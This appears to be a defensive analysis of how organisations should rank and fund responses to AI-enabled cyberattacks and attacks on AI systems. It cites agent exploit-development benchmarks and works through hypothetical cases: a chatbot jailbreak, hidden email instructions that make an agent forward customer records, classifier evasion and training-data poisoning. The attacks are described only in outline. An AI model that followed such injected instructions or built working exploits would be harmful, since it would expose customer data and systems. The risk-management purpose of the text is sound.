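AI agents could shorten the delay by doing the slow work of turning a known flaw into a working attack. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) tested agents on 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the Linux kernel. For each flaw, an agent received an input that triggers it and had two hours to develop that input into an attack that runs code of the attacker's choice. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws (17%) and GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%), up from 54 (6%) for GPT-5.4.

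GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per flaw, successful or not. That works out at about $259 per working exploit:

> 898 × $34.55 ÷ 120 ≈ $259

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The developers had switched off the models' safeguards, and the software ran without standard protections such as shuffling where code sits in memory. With those protections on, the agents still sometimes succeeded, but much less often. The test was harder in another way, because the agents did not have the software developer's patch, which a real attacker can study once it is public. Both companies have since released stronger models, which would probably do better.

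Criminals have been slower than the benchmark might suggest. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in May that Google had confirmed the first case of criminals using AI to develop a working exploit for a flaw the vendor didn't know about. The criminals planned to use it on a mass scale, but their own mistakes probably interfered. Rapid7 found that only 8% of the threat reports it tracked in the third quarter involved an operational use of AI. Christiaan Beek, who runs its intelligence team, complains that company boards wrongly assume attackers are exploiting far more flaws because far more are being found.

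*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67.3% had used Anthropic's models to write malware, and 6.5% had used them to move through a network after breaking in. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

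Better detection may explain part of that rise, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. Their sample also includes only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in detail. The risk score adds up the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact, so a high score doesn't mean that an attack worked. Still, the accounts' activity shifted from writing malware towards exploring networks and extracting data, which better detection alone wouldn't obviously produce. Technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score, which suggests that less skilled attackers can now get dangerous help.

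By late November the rise had reached ordinary victims, and the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Three weeks earlier, Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, had written that experts hadn't yet seen exploitation increase to match the large number of new flaws. So a defender who relied on public reports might have learned of the change about two months late, which is a large D in the formula above.

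But the NCSC also stressed that attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, and standard good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. A company that had ranked its fixes by past exploitation, and then made them, would have been well prepared, because its list would have been about right even though it underestimated the number of attempts per year.

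Lists of previously exploited flaws may become a poorer guide to what to defend first if AI models can break into systems without a known weakness to target. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that on 1 December the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk after two AI models solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which contained no planted flaw.

### Harms too rare to count

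For a few harms, defenders would learn the base rate far too late. Suppose an AI-assisted biological attack has a 1% chance of happening in any year. A government that wanted to see one before acting would wait 100 years on average, and would then suffer the loss it meant to prevent. Nor would a few quiet decades show that the risk is low, since twenty years without an attack are consistent with any annual chance up to about 14%.

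Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) write in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* that AI developers and government institutes now treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack, whether cyber, biological or chemical, as a credible concern. They examine which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to one, and end with nine falsifiable predictions.

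This is a sensible substitute for a base rate because it replaces a number nobody can measure with several claims people can check. For example, researchers can test how much a model helps a novice without waiting for a novice to attack anyone. They can separately examine how many people have tried to get such weapons and where those attempts failed.

The danger is that a huge loss multiplied by a made-up probability can justify any expense. One safeguard is to turn the calculation round and ask how likely the event would have to be for the defence to pay:

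> break-even chance = yearly cost of the defence ÷ (loss × share of the risk it removes)

Suppose a filter costs a developer $20 million a year, including the cost of blocking harmless requests, and removes a tenth of the risk of an attack that would do $50 billion of damage. The filter is worth its cost if the annual chance of the attack is above 0.4%. If all serious estimates are well above 0.4%, or all are well below it, the developer doesn't need a precise one. If they range from 0.01% to 3%, the developer can't tell whether the filter is worth its cost and should look for a cheaper filter or better evidence.

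The public would bear most of that $50 billion. A developer that counted only its own losses would spend too little on defense, which is a reason for governments to take part in the decision. Defense is mainly the job of whoever controls the model, because a shop that rents the model for its website can do very little about biological weapons.

### A rule for acting early

A defender should act before an attack is in use when the expected loss that only early action can prevent exceeds the extra cost of acting now. As a formula:

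> q × r × t × s > (1 − q) × C

Here q is the chance that attackers take up the attack during the planning period, and r is the loss per month once they do. An early start avoids t months of exposure, where t comes from the formula for L, G and D, and s is the share of the loss that the defence prevents. C is the cost of the defence, multiplied by 1 − q because waiting saves that money only if the attack never comes.

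For example, a company is about to launch an assistant that reads email and pays invoices, and nobody has attacked it yet. Having a person approve every payment to a new supplier would cost $15,000 for the year. If the company waited for an attack, it would need a month to notice and three months to add the approval step. The attack is profitable, easy and aimed at a common kind of product, so the company puts q, the chance of an attack, at 30%. It expects to lose $50,000 a month under attack and thinks the approvals would prevent 80% of that.

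> 0.3 × $50,000 × 4 × 0.8 = $48,000
>
> 0.7 × $15,000 = $10,500

The early defence would still be worthwhile if q were only 9%, so the company needn't worry much about whether the 30% estimate is right.

A company that runs self-driving delivery vans might ask the same question about altered road signs. Training a more robust model would cost $400,000 and take six months. If the company waited for attacks before starting, it would also need a month to notice them. A campaign against the vans could cause serious crashes, so the company estimates the loss at $2 million a month, half of which the new model would prevent. But the attack brings no profit and has no known victims after nine years, so the company sets q at 0.5%.

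> 0.005 × $2,000,000 × 7 × 0.5 = $35,000
>
> 0.995 × $400,000 = $398,000

The robust model fails by a factor of eleven, and q would have to be above 5% for it to pass.

The rule applies to a particular defence, so the company shouldn't necessarily ignore an attack because one defence fails. For $20,000, the vans could instead check each sign against a map. The company could add this check in a month, so starting early would avoid only two months of exposure, worth about $10,000 at the same 50% effectiveness. On attacks alone, the map check fails the rule too, but it would also help with faded or stolen signs. If that help is worth another $10,000, the company should buy the check now.

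A defender who decides to wait can make waiting safer by shortening L and D. The van company could record every disagreement between camera and map, which would help it notice an attack sooner, and keep a tested way to slow the vans down while it investigates. It should also write down in advance what would lead it to stop waiting, such as a confirmed attack on another fleet or a ready-made sticker kit for sale. Another paper with a higher success rate on the same image classifier wouldn't be on that list, because it wouldn't change what an attacker gains or how easily a criminal could carry out the attack on a public road.

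## Ranking a queue of findings: a worked example

A hypothetical online payments company has a chatbot for customers, an agent that reads and answers email, and a classifier that flags fraudulent payments. Its security team has five findings to deal with. The figures in this example are illustrative.

- A: A paper describes a jailbreak that works on the chatbot. People mostly use it to get free help with unrelated tasks, so each success costs the company very little.
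- B: A blog post shows how hidden instructions in an email can make an agent forward customer records.
- C: A paper describes how to alter a fraudulent payment slightly so that a classifier passes it.
- D: A paper describes how to plant false records in the data that a fraud classifier learns from.
- E: Attackers are exploiting a flaw in a software library that the email agent uses, and a patch is available.

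The company estimates the three terms of the expected-loss formula for each finding:

| Finding | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Loss per success | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: chatbot jailbreak | 2,000 | 30% | $20 | $12,000 |
| B: email injection | 50 | 2% | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| C: classifier evasion | 0.05 | 50% | $400,000 | $10,000 |
| D: data poisoning | 0.01 | 20% | $2,000,000 | $4,000 |
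| E: library flaw | 4 | 25% | $300,000 | $300,000 |

The fixes differ in price and in how much of the loss they remove, so the company also works out what each dollar buys:

> loss avoided per dollar = expected annual loss × share removed ÷ cost of the fix

| Finding | Fix | Cost | Share of loss removed | Loss avoided per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | Install the patch | $5,000 | 95% | $57 |
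| B | Limit what the agent can send, and to whom | $60,000 | 80% | $2 |
| D | Check new training data | $15,000 | 70% | $0.19 |
| A | Add a filter to the chatbot | $40,000 | 50% | $0.15 |
| C | Train a more robust classifier | $200,000 | 60% | $0.03 |

On these estimates, the company should install the patch and limit the email agent, but skip the other three fixes because they would cost more than they save. If each fix lasted three years at no extra cost, the savings would triple, but those three would still not pay for themselves.

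Suppose the company ranked the findings by number of papers instead, and the order was C, A, D, B, E. With a budget of $200,000, it would spend everything on the robust classifier and avoid $6,000 of losses a year. If it ranked them by loss avoided per dollar, it would spend $65,000 and avoid $405,000. Ranking by severity also does badly, because it puts poisoning first and evasion second, and those two fixes cost $215,000 and avoid $8,800.

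The ranking depends heavily on the number of attempts per year, which is usually the least certain estimate. With two evasion attempts a year instead of one in 20 years, the robust classifier would be worth buying. The figures in this example are invented, so they aren't evidence that real companies lose this much by following the literature.

### Changing the estimates

The company can test how much its uncertainty about the number of attempts matters by multiplying its estimates for A, C and D by ten. The poisoning fix then avoids about $1.90 of losses per dollar spent and the chatbot filter $1.50, so both become worth buying. The robust classifier avoids only $0.30. The company therefore has a reason to learn more about jailbreak and poisoning attempts, but a better estimate of evasion attempts would change its decision only if the true number were more than 33 times the current estimate.

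It should test the fixes it plans to buy the same way, by dividing the number of attempts by ten. The patch would still avoid $5.70 in losses per dollar spent. The limits on the email agent would avoid only $0.20, and they stop paying for themselves once attempts fall below 25 a year. This makes B the least certain decision on the list, even though it ranks second.

Stogner and Voicu (2026), in *Measuring Return on Risk Reduction*, a guide from the FAIR Institute, which promotes the measurement of cyber risk in money, recommend estimating what better information is worth before paying for it. Suppose the company thinks there is a one-in-five chance that any attempts figure is wrong by a factor of ten, in the direction that could change the decision. If there are really 20,000 jailbreak attempts a year, the chatbot filter would avoid $60,000 for $40,000, a gain of $20,000. The company will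 miss that gain unless it checks, so checking is worth at most

> 0.2 × $20,000 = $4,000

With only five attempts a year against the email agent, the company would spend $60,000 on checking to avoid $12,000 in losses from bad purchases, a net loss of $48,000.

| Finding | Attempts now | Attempts at which the fix breaks even | Most that a better figure is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: chatbot jailbreak | 2,000 | 13,333 | $4,000 |
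| B: email injection | 50 | 25 | $9,600 |
| C: classifier evasion | 0.05 | 1.7 | $0 |
| D: data poisoning | 0.01 | 0.05 | $2,600 |
| E: library flaw | 4 | 0.07 | $0 |

The company should start by searching its stored email for hidden instructions, which is the most valuable check and takes fairly little work. It can count jailbreak attempts in a sample of chatbot conversations. It can't learn much about poisoning by watching for attempts, because at the estimated rate of one per century it would almost certainly see none. It would learn more by finding out who can add records to the training data. If no outsider can, the company can lower that estimate.

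None of these checks should delay the patch. SSVC, the decision tree for software flaws, would also give priority to a flaw that attackers are already using.

The company expects to lose only $4,000 a year to poisoning, but a single successful attack would cost $2 million. If that loss would bankrupt the company, the $15,000 check or insurance may be worth buying even at a price above the expected saving.

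### Intake

A real company would receive findings continually and need a procedure for ranking them. *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook* (Lebo) gives a five-step method for estimating AI-related losses, and several companies have published how they handle incoming reports. No company seems to have published results for a complete procedure that ranks attacks on AI models by expected loss, so the steps below combine practices from different sources.

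The first step is to record each finding in the same form: which system it affects, what the attacker needs, what the attacker gets, and whether anyone has used the attack. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes how the company, which makes search and security software, sorts vulnerability reports, most of which seem to concern ordinary software. Elastic received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. An AI system now analyses each report in eight stages, and a second review scores the flaw before receiving the first analysis. The system recommends rejecting about 70% of reports at this point, but a person makes every final decision.

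Elastic considers the most important stage to be checking who would realistically carry out the attack, whether that person already has equivalent access, and whether the attack works only with unusual settings. These checks work equally well for attacks on AI models. For example, an employee who can already read every customer record gains nothing by tricking the email agent into revealing one.

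Elastic found that the most common cause of wrong decisions, by people and by AI, was accepting the report's own description of the problem. Early versions of its system did this in over 30% of analyses. A reviewer who reads "critical" in the first line tends to look for reasons to agree. The company in the example could remove the claimed severity and success rate from each finding before the first reviewer sees it.

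The biggest improvement in accuracy came from telling the system how often Elastic had accepted each type of report in the past. Some types had acceptance rates below 10% and others above 50%. Using these base rates is sensible, but they describe what Elastic's staff accepted, not what attackers did.

The system agreed with people on 85% of 764 past reports, but most reports may be easy to reject correctly. Rice, in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis*, says about 25% of reports across the bounty platform HackerOne are valid. If Elastic's reports are similar, a system that rejected every one would agree with people about 75% of the time. On a smaller sample that Elastic used to tune the system, people had rejected almost a third of the reports it would have accepted. At about $2 a report, the system is still useful for a first look, as long as people also check some of its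 rejections.

An AI system that reads reports from strangers is itself exposed to prompt injection. To limit this risk, Elastic lets its system write only to storage. Separate software posts the results as an internal comment, and the AI never holds the password for the reporting platform.

AI developers' intake rules are a poor guide to what a company should defend, because they mainly determine which reports earn a reward. OpenAI (2026) excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty, though it runs private programmes for some of them. Google (2023) excluded issues it already knew about from its AI bounty. Excluding known issues makes sense for payments, but a known flaw that nobody has fixed still belongs in the company's queue.

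### Duplicates

Lee writes in *Navigating the AI Wave* that vulnerability reports across the industry more than doubled after more advanced AI models came out in February. Some reports are duplicates, including some sent to curl, so HackerOne uses AI agents to find the duplicates. Duplicates are harder to identify among published attacks on models because the same attack often has several names, as GCG does.

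The company can group findings by the system they affect, the weakness they exploit and what the attacker gets. If two blog posts describe hiding instructions in an email to make the agent forward records, they would share one entry and one estimate of the number of attempts, so that the company doesn't count the same expected loss twice. The entry should still include both versions of the attack, because a fix that stops one may not stop the other.

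Merging entries can also hide a change in the threat. If the second post describes the same technique but includes server logs from a real victim, it adds evidence that attackers are using the technique. Whoever merges the entries should then update the estimate of attempts per year.

### Reproduction on the company's own system

The company should test an attack on its own system before relying on the published success rate. Rebuilding a published jailbreak has become quick. In *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), AI agents rebuilt 30 jailbreaks from the papers and any available code, taking an average of 28 minutes each. Under the papers' own test conditions, the average success rate was within 0.3 percentage points of the published one, though individual results ranged from 16 points lower to 20 points higher.

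The results varied much more from model to model. One attack succeeded on 100% of requests to one model and 0% of requests to another. The 30 attacks averaged a 29.5% success rate against GPT-5.1, which is no longer a current model, but individual rates ranged from 0% to 94%. So even if the paper behind finding A reports 90%, the company might be right to enter 30% after testing its own chatbot.

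Reproducing findings also removes those that don't apply. Elastic confirms only about half of the reports it tries to reproduce, and the others often fail because the researcher used an old version. Microsoft requires attacks reported to its Copilot bounty program to work on the latest, fully patched version. The company in this example should test the complete system, with its filters and permissions in place, on a copy that holds no real customer data.

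A few failed tries don't prove that an attack won't work. If the email injection succeeds 2% of the time, the chance that ten tries all fail is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. The company would need 149 tries to have a 95% chance of at least one success. OpenAI accepts reports of agent hijacking only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. A company that copied this threshold could throw out finding B, its second-largest source of expected loss.

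It can also be hard to tell whether an attack has succeeded. *URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026) describes a report to OpenAI that ChatGPT had revealed other people's private data. One difficulty was telling a real leak from text the model had made up. OpenAI's bounty programme reopened the report, gave it top priority and paid $2,000. This is the researcher's own account, but the bounty platform also lists the flaw as accepted and fixed. The company could avoid this problem by planting unique fake records in its test system, since a model is very unlikely to invent one by chance.

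### An estimate with a range

Suppose the search of stored email supports the figure of 50 injection attempts a year. The company is now 90% sure that the attempts and the chance of success are each within a factor of three of its estimates, and that the loss is within a factor of two. If all three were at their lowest, the expected annual loss would be about $8,000, and if all were at their highest, it would be $2.7 million. It's unlikely that all three are wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, they combine as follows:

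> combined factor = exp √[(ln 3)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 2)²] ≈ 5.5

The 90% range for the expected loss is therefore about $27,000 to $820,000, and each dollar spent on the fix avoids between $0.40 and $11 of loss. The fix has about a one-in-four chance of not paying for itself. The company should probably buy it anyway, because the possible savings are much larger than the possible waste, but it could first look for a cheaper version. Blocking email to new outside addresses might remove most of the loss for much less than $60,000.

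The patch would almost certainly still pay for itself with the same uncertainty. This pattern seems to be common. *Uncertainty in Cyber Security Investments* (2017) calculated the best set of security measures for several budgets as the estimates became less certain. For one budget, the best set included the same two measures at every level of uncertainty, and only the use of the remaining money changed. A company can therefore act on its clearest decisions before settling the close ones.

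### Action and reasons to reopen a decision

Each finding should leave the queue with a decision, a person responsible and a date. The company might install the patch today, limit the email agent within a month, count jailbreak attempts before deciding on a filter, and accept the risk of evasion for now. It also needs a faster route for emergencies. Anthropic, for example, has announced a team to monitor its main channels around the clock for jailbreak reports, and promises to start on preliminary protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak is in the most severe class.

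An accepted risk needs a list of events that would reopen the decision. For the company in the example, these could be:

- A similar company confirms that criminals have used the attack.
- One of the company's own systems gains new powers. If the chatbot could look up customer accounts and the loss per jailbreak rose from $20 to $200, the filter would avoid $1.50 per dollar instead of $0.15.
- The supplier changes the model, so the old test results may no longer hold.
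- A cheaper fix becomes available.
- Another open finding makes this one worse. For example, a flaw that gave outsiders access to the training data would make poisoning much easier.
- The person who reported the finding provides new evidence.

The company can add other new papers about the attack to its existing entry and use them the next time it tests the system.

### How the procedure fails

The calculation can make guesses look like measurements. The poisoning fix ranks above the chatbot filter, at $0.19 against $0.15, but the difference is meaningless when the estimated number of attempts could be wrong by a factor of ten. An analyst could avoid most of this problem by reporting only whether each fix clearly pays for itself, clearly doesn't, or is too close to call.

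Simple mistakes also survive because the result looks exact. Stogner and Voicu give the example of a bank that expects to lose $850,000 a year to ransomware and can pay $700,000 up front for an email filter. They calculate a first-year return of 21% by subtracting the cost from the whole $850,000. But the filter removes only two-thirds of the loss, or $567,000, so by their own formula the return is

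> ($567,000 − $700,000) ÷ $700,000 = −19%

Their three-year calculation does include the share removed, and the filter still looks worthwhile over that period.

People with an interest in the result can choose the inputs. A head of the fraud team who wants the robust classifier might raise the estimated rate of evasion attempts from one in 20 years to two a year. The fix would then avoid $1.20 in losses per dollar spent, and nobody could easily disprove the new rate. ENISA's *Introduction to Return on Security Investment* (2012), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, warns that such calculations are easy to manipulate. It reprints an example from the security writer Bruce Schneier in which a chlorine plant could justify spending anywhere from $10 to $100,000 a year against terrorism, depending on its guesses.

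ENISA advises companies to rely on their own incident history instead of vendors' studies. That helps with jailbreaks and email injection but not with attacks the company has never seen. For those, someone who gains nothing from the purchase of a fix could estimate the number of attempts and write down the reasons before learning what the fix costs.

After a year, the company can also compare its estimates with what happened. It should compare the number of attempts, because successes are too rare to be informative. With 50 injection attempts and a 2% chance of success each, it would have a 36% chance of seeing no successes even if both estimates were right.

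Even with a good ranking, a security team may fix the wrong findings if managers judge it by the number it closes. The team could close A, C and D and report that it had dealt with three out of five, after spending $255,000 to avoid $14,800 of losses. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) recommends measuring the risk removed and how long systems stayed exposed.

The list in the example has another weakness, which is that it pairs each finding with one fix. Suppose a person could review every unusually large payment, whatever the classifier decides, for $10,000 a year. This would remove 80% of the loss from both evasion and poisoning:

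| Finding credited | Loss avoided | Loss avoided per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion only | $8,000 | $0.80 |
| Poisoning only | $3,200 | $0.32 |
| Both | $11,200 | $1.12 |

The review pays for itself only if the company counts what it would prevent under both findings, so the company should list fixes as well as findings and add up everything each fix would prevent. The margin is small, so this decision would also need a range.

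Adding up the savings from each defense can also count some of them twice. Limiting what the email agent can send might halve the damage from the library flaw too, because an attacker who took over the agent could do less with it. Without the patch, the limits would avoid another $150,000 a year of the $300,000 the flaw was expected to cost. The patch avoids $285,000 of that, so once it is installed, the limits avoid only $7,500 of the remaining $15,000. Adding $150,000 to $285,000 would give $435,000 in avoided losses, which is more than the flaw's entire expected cost.

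When many fixes overlap, the company needs to compare whole sets of them. *Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment* (2015) treats this as a knapsack problem, which means choosing the most valuable set of items that fits a limit. Léveillé and Jaskolka (2025), in *A Scalable Game-Theoretic Approach for Selecting Security Controls from Standardized Catalogues*, also account for the kinds of attacker the company expects and for fixes that depend on one another. For five findings, a spreadsheet is enough. The company can recalculate the remaining losses after each purchase before choosing the next fix.
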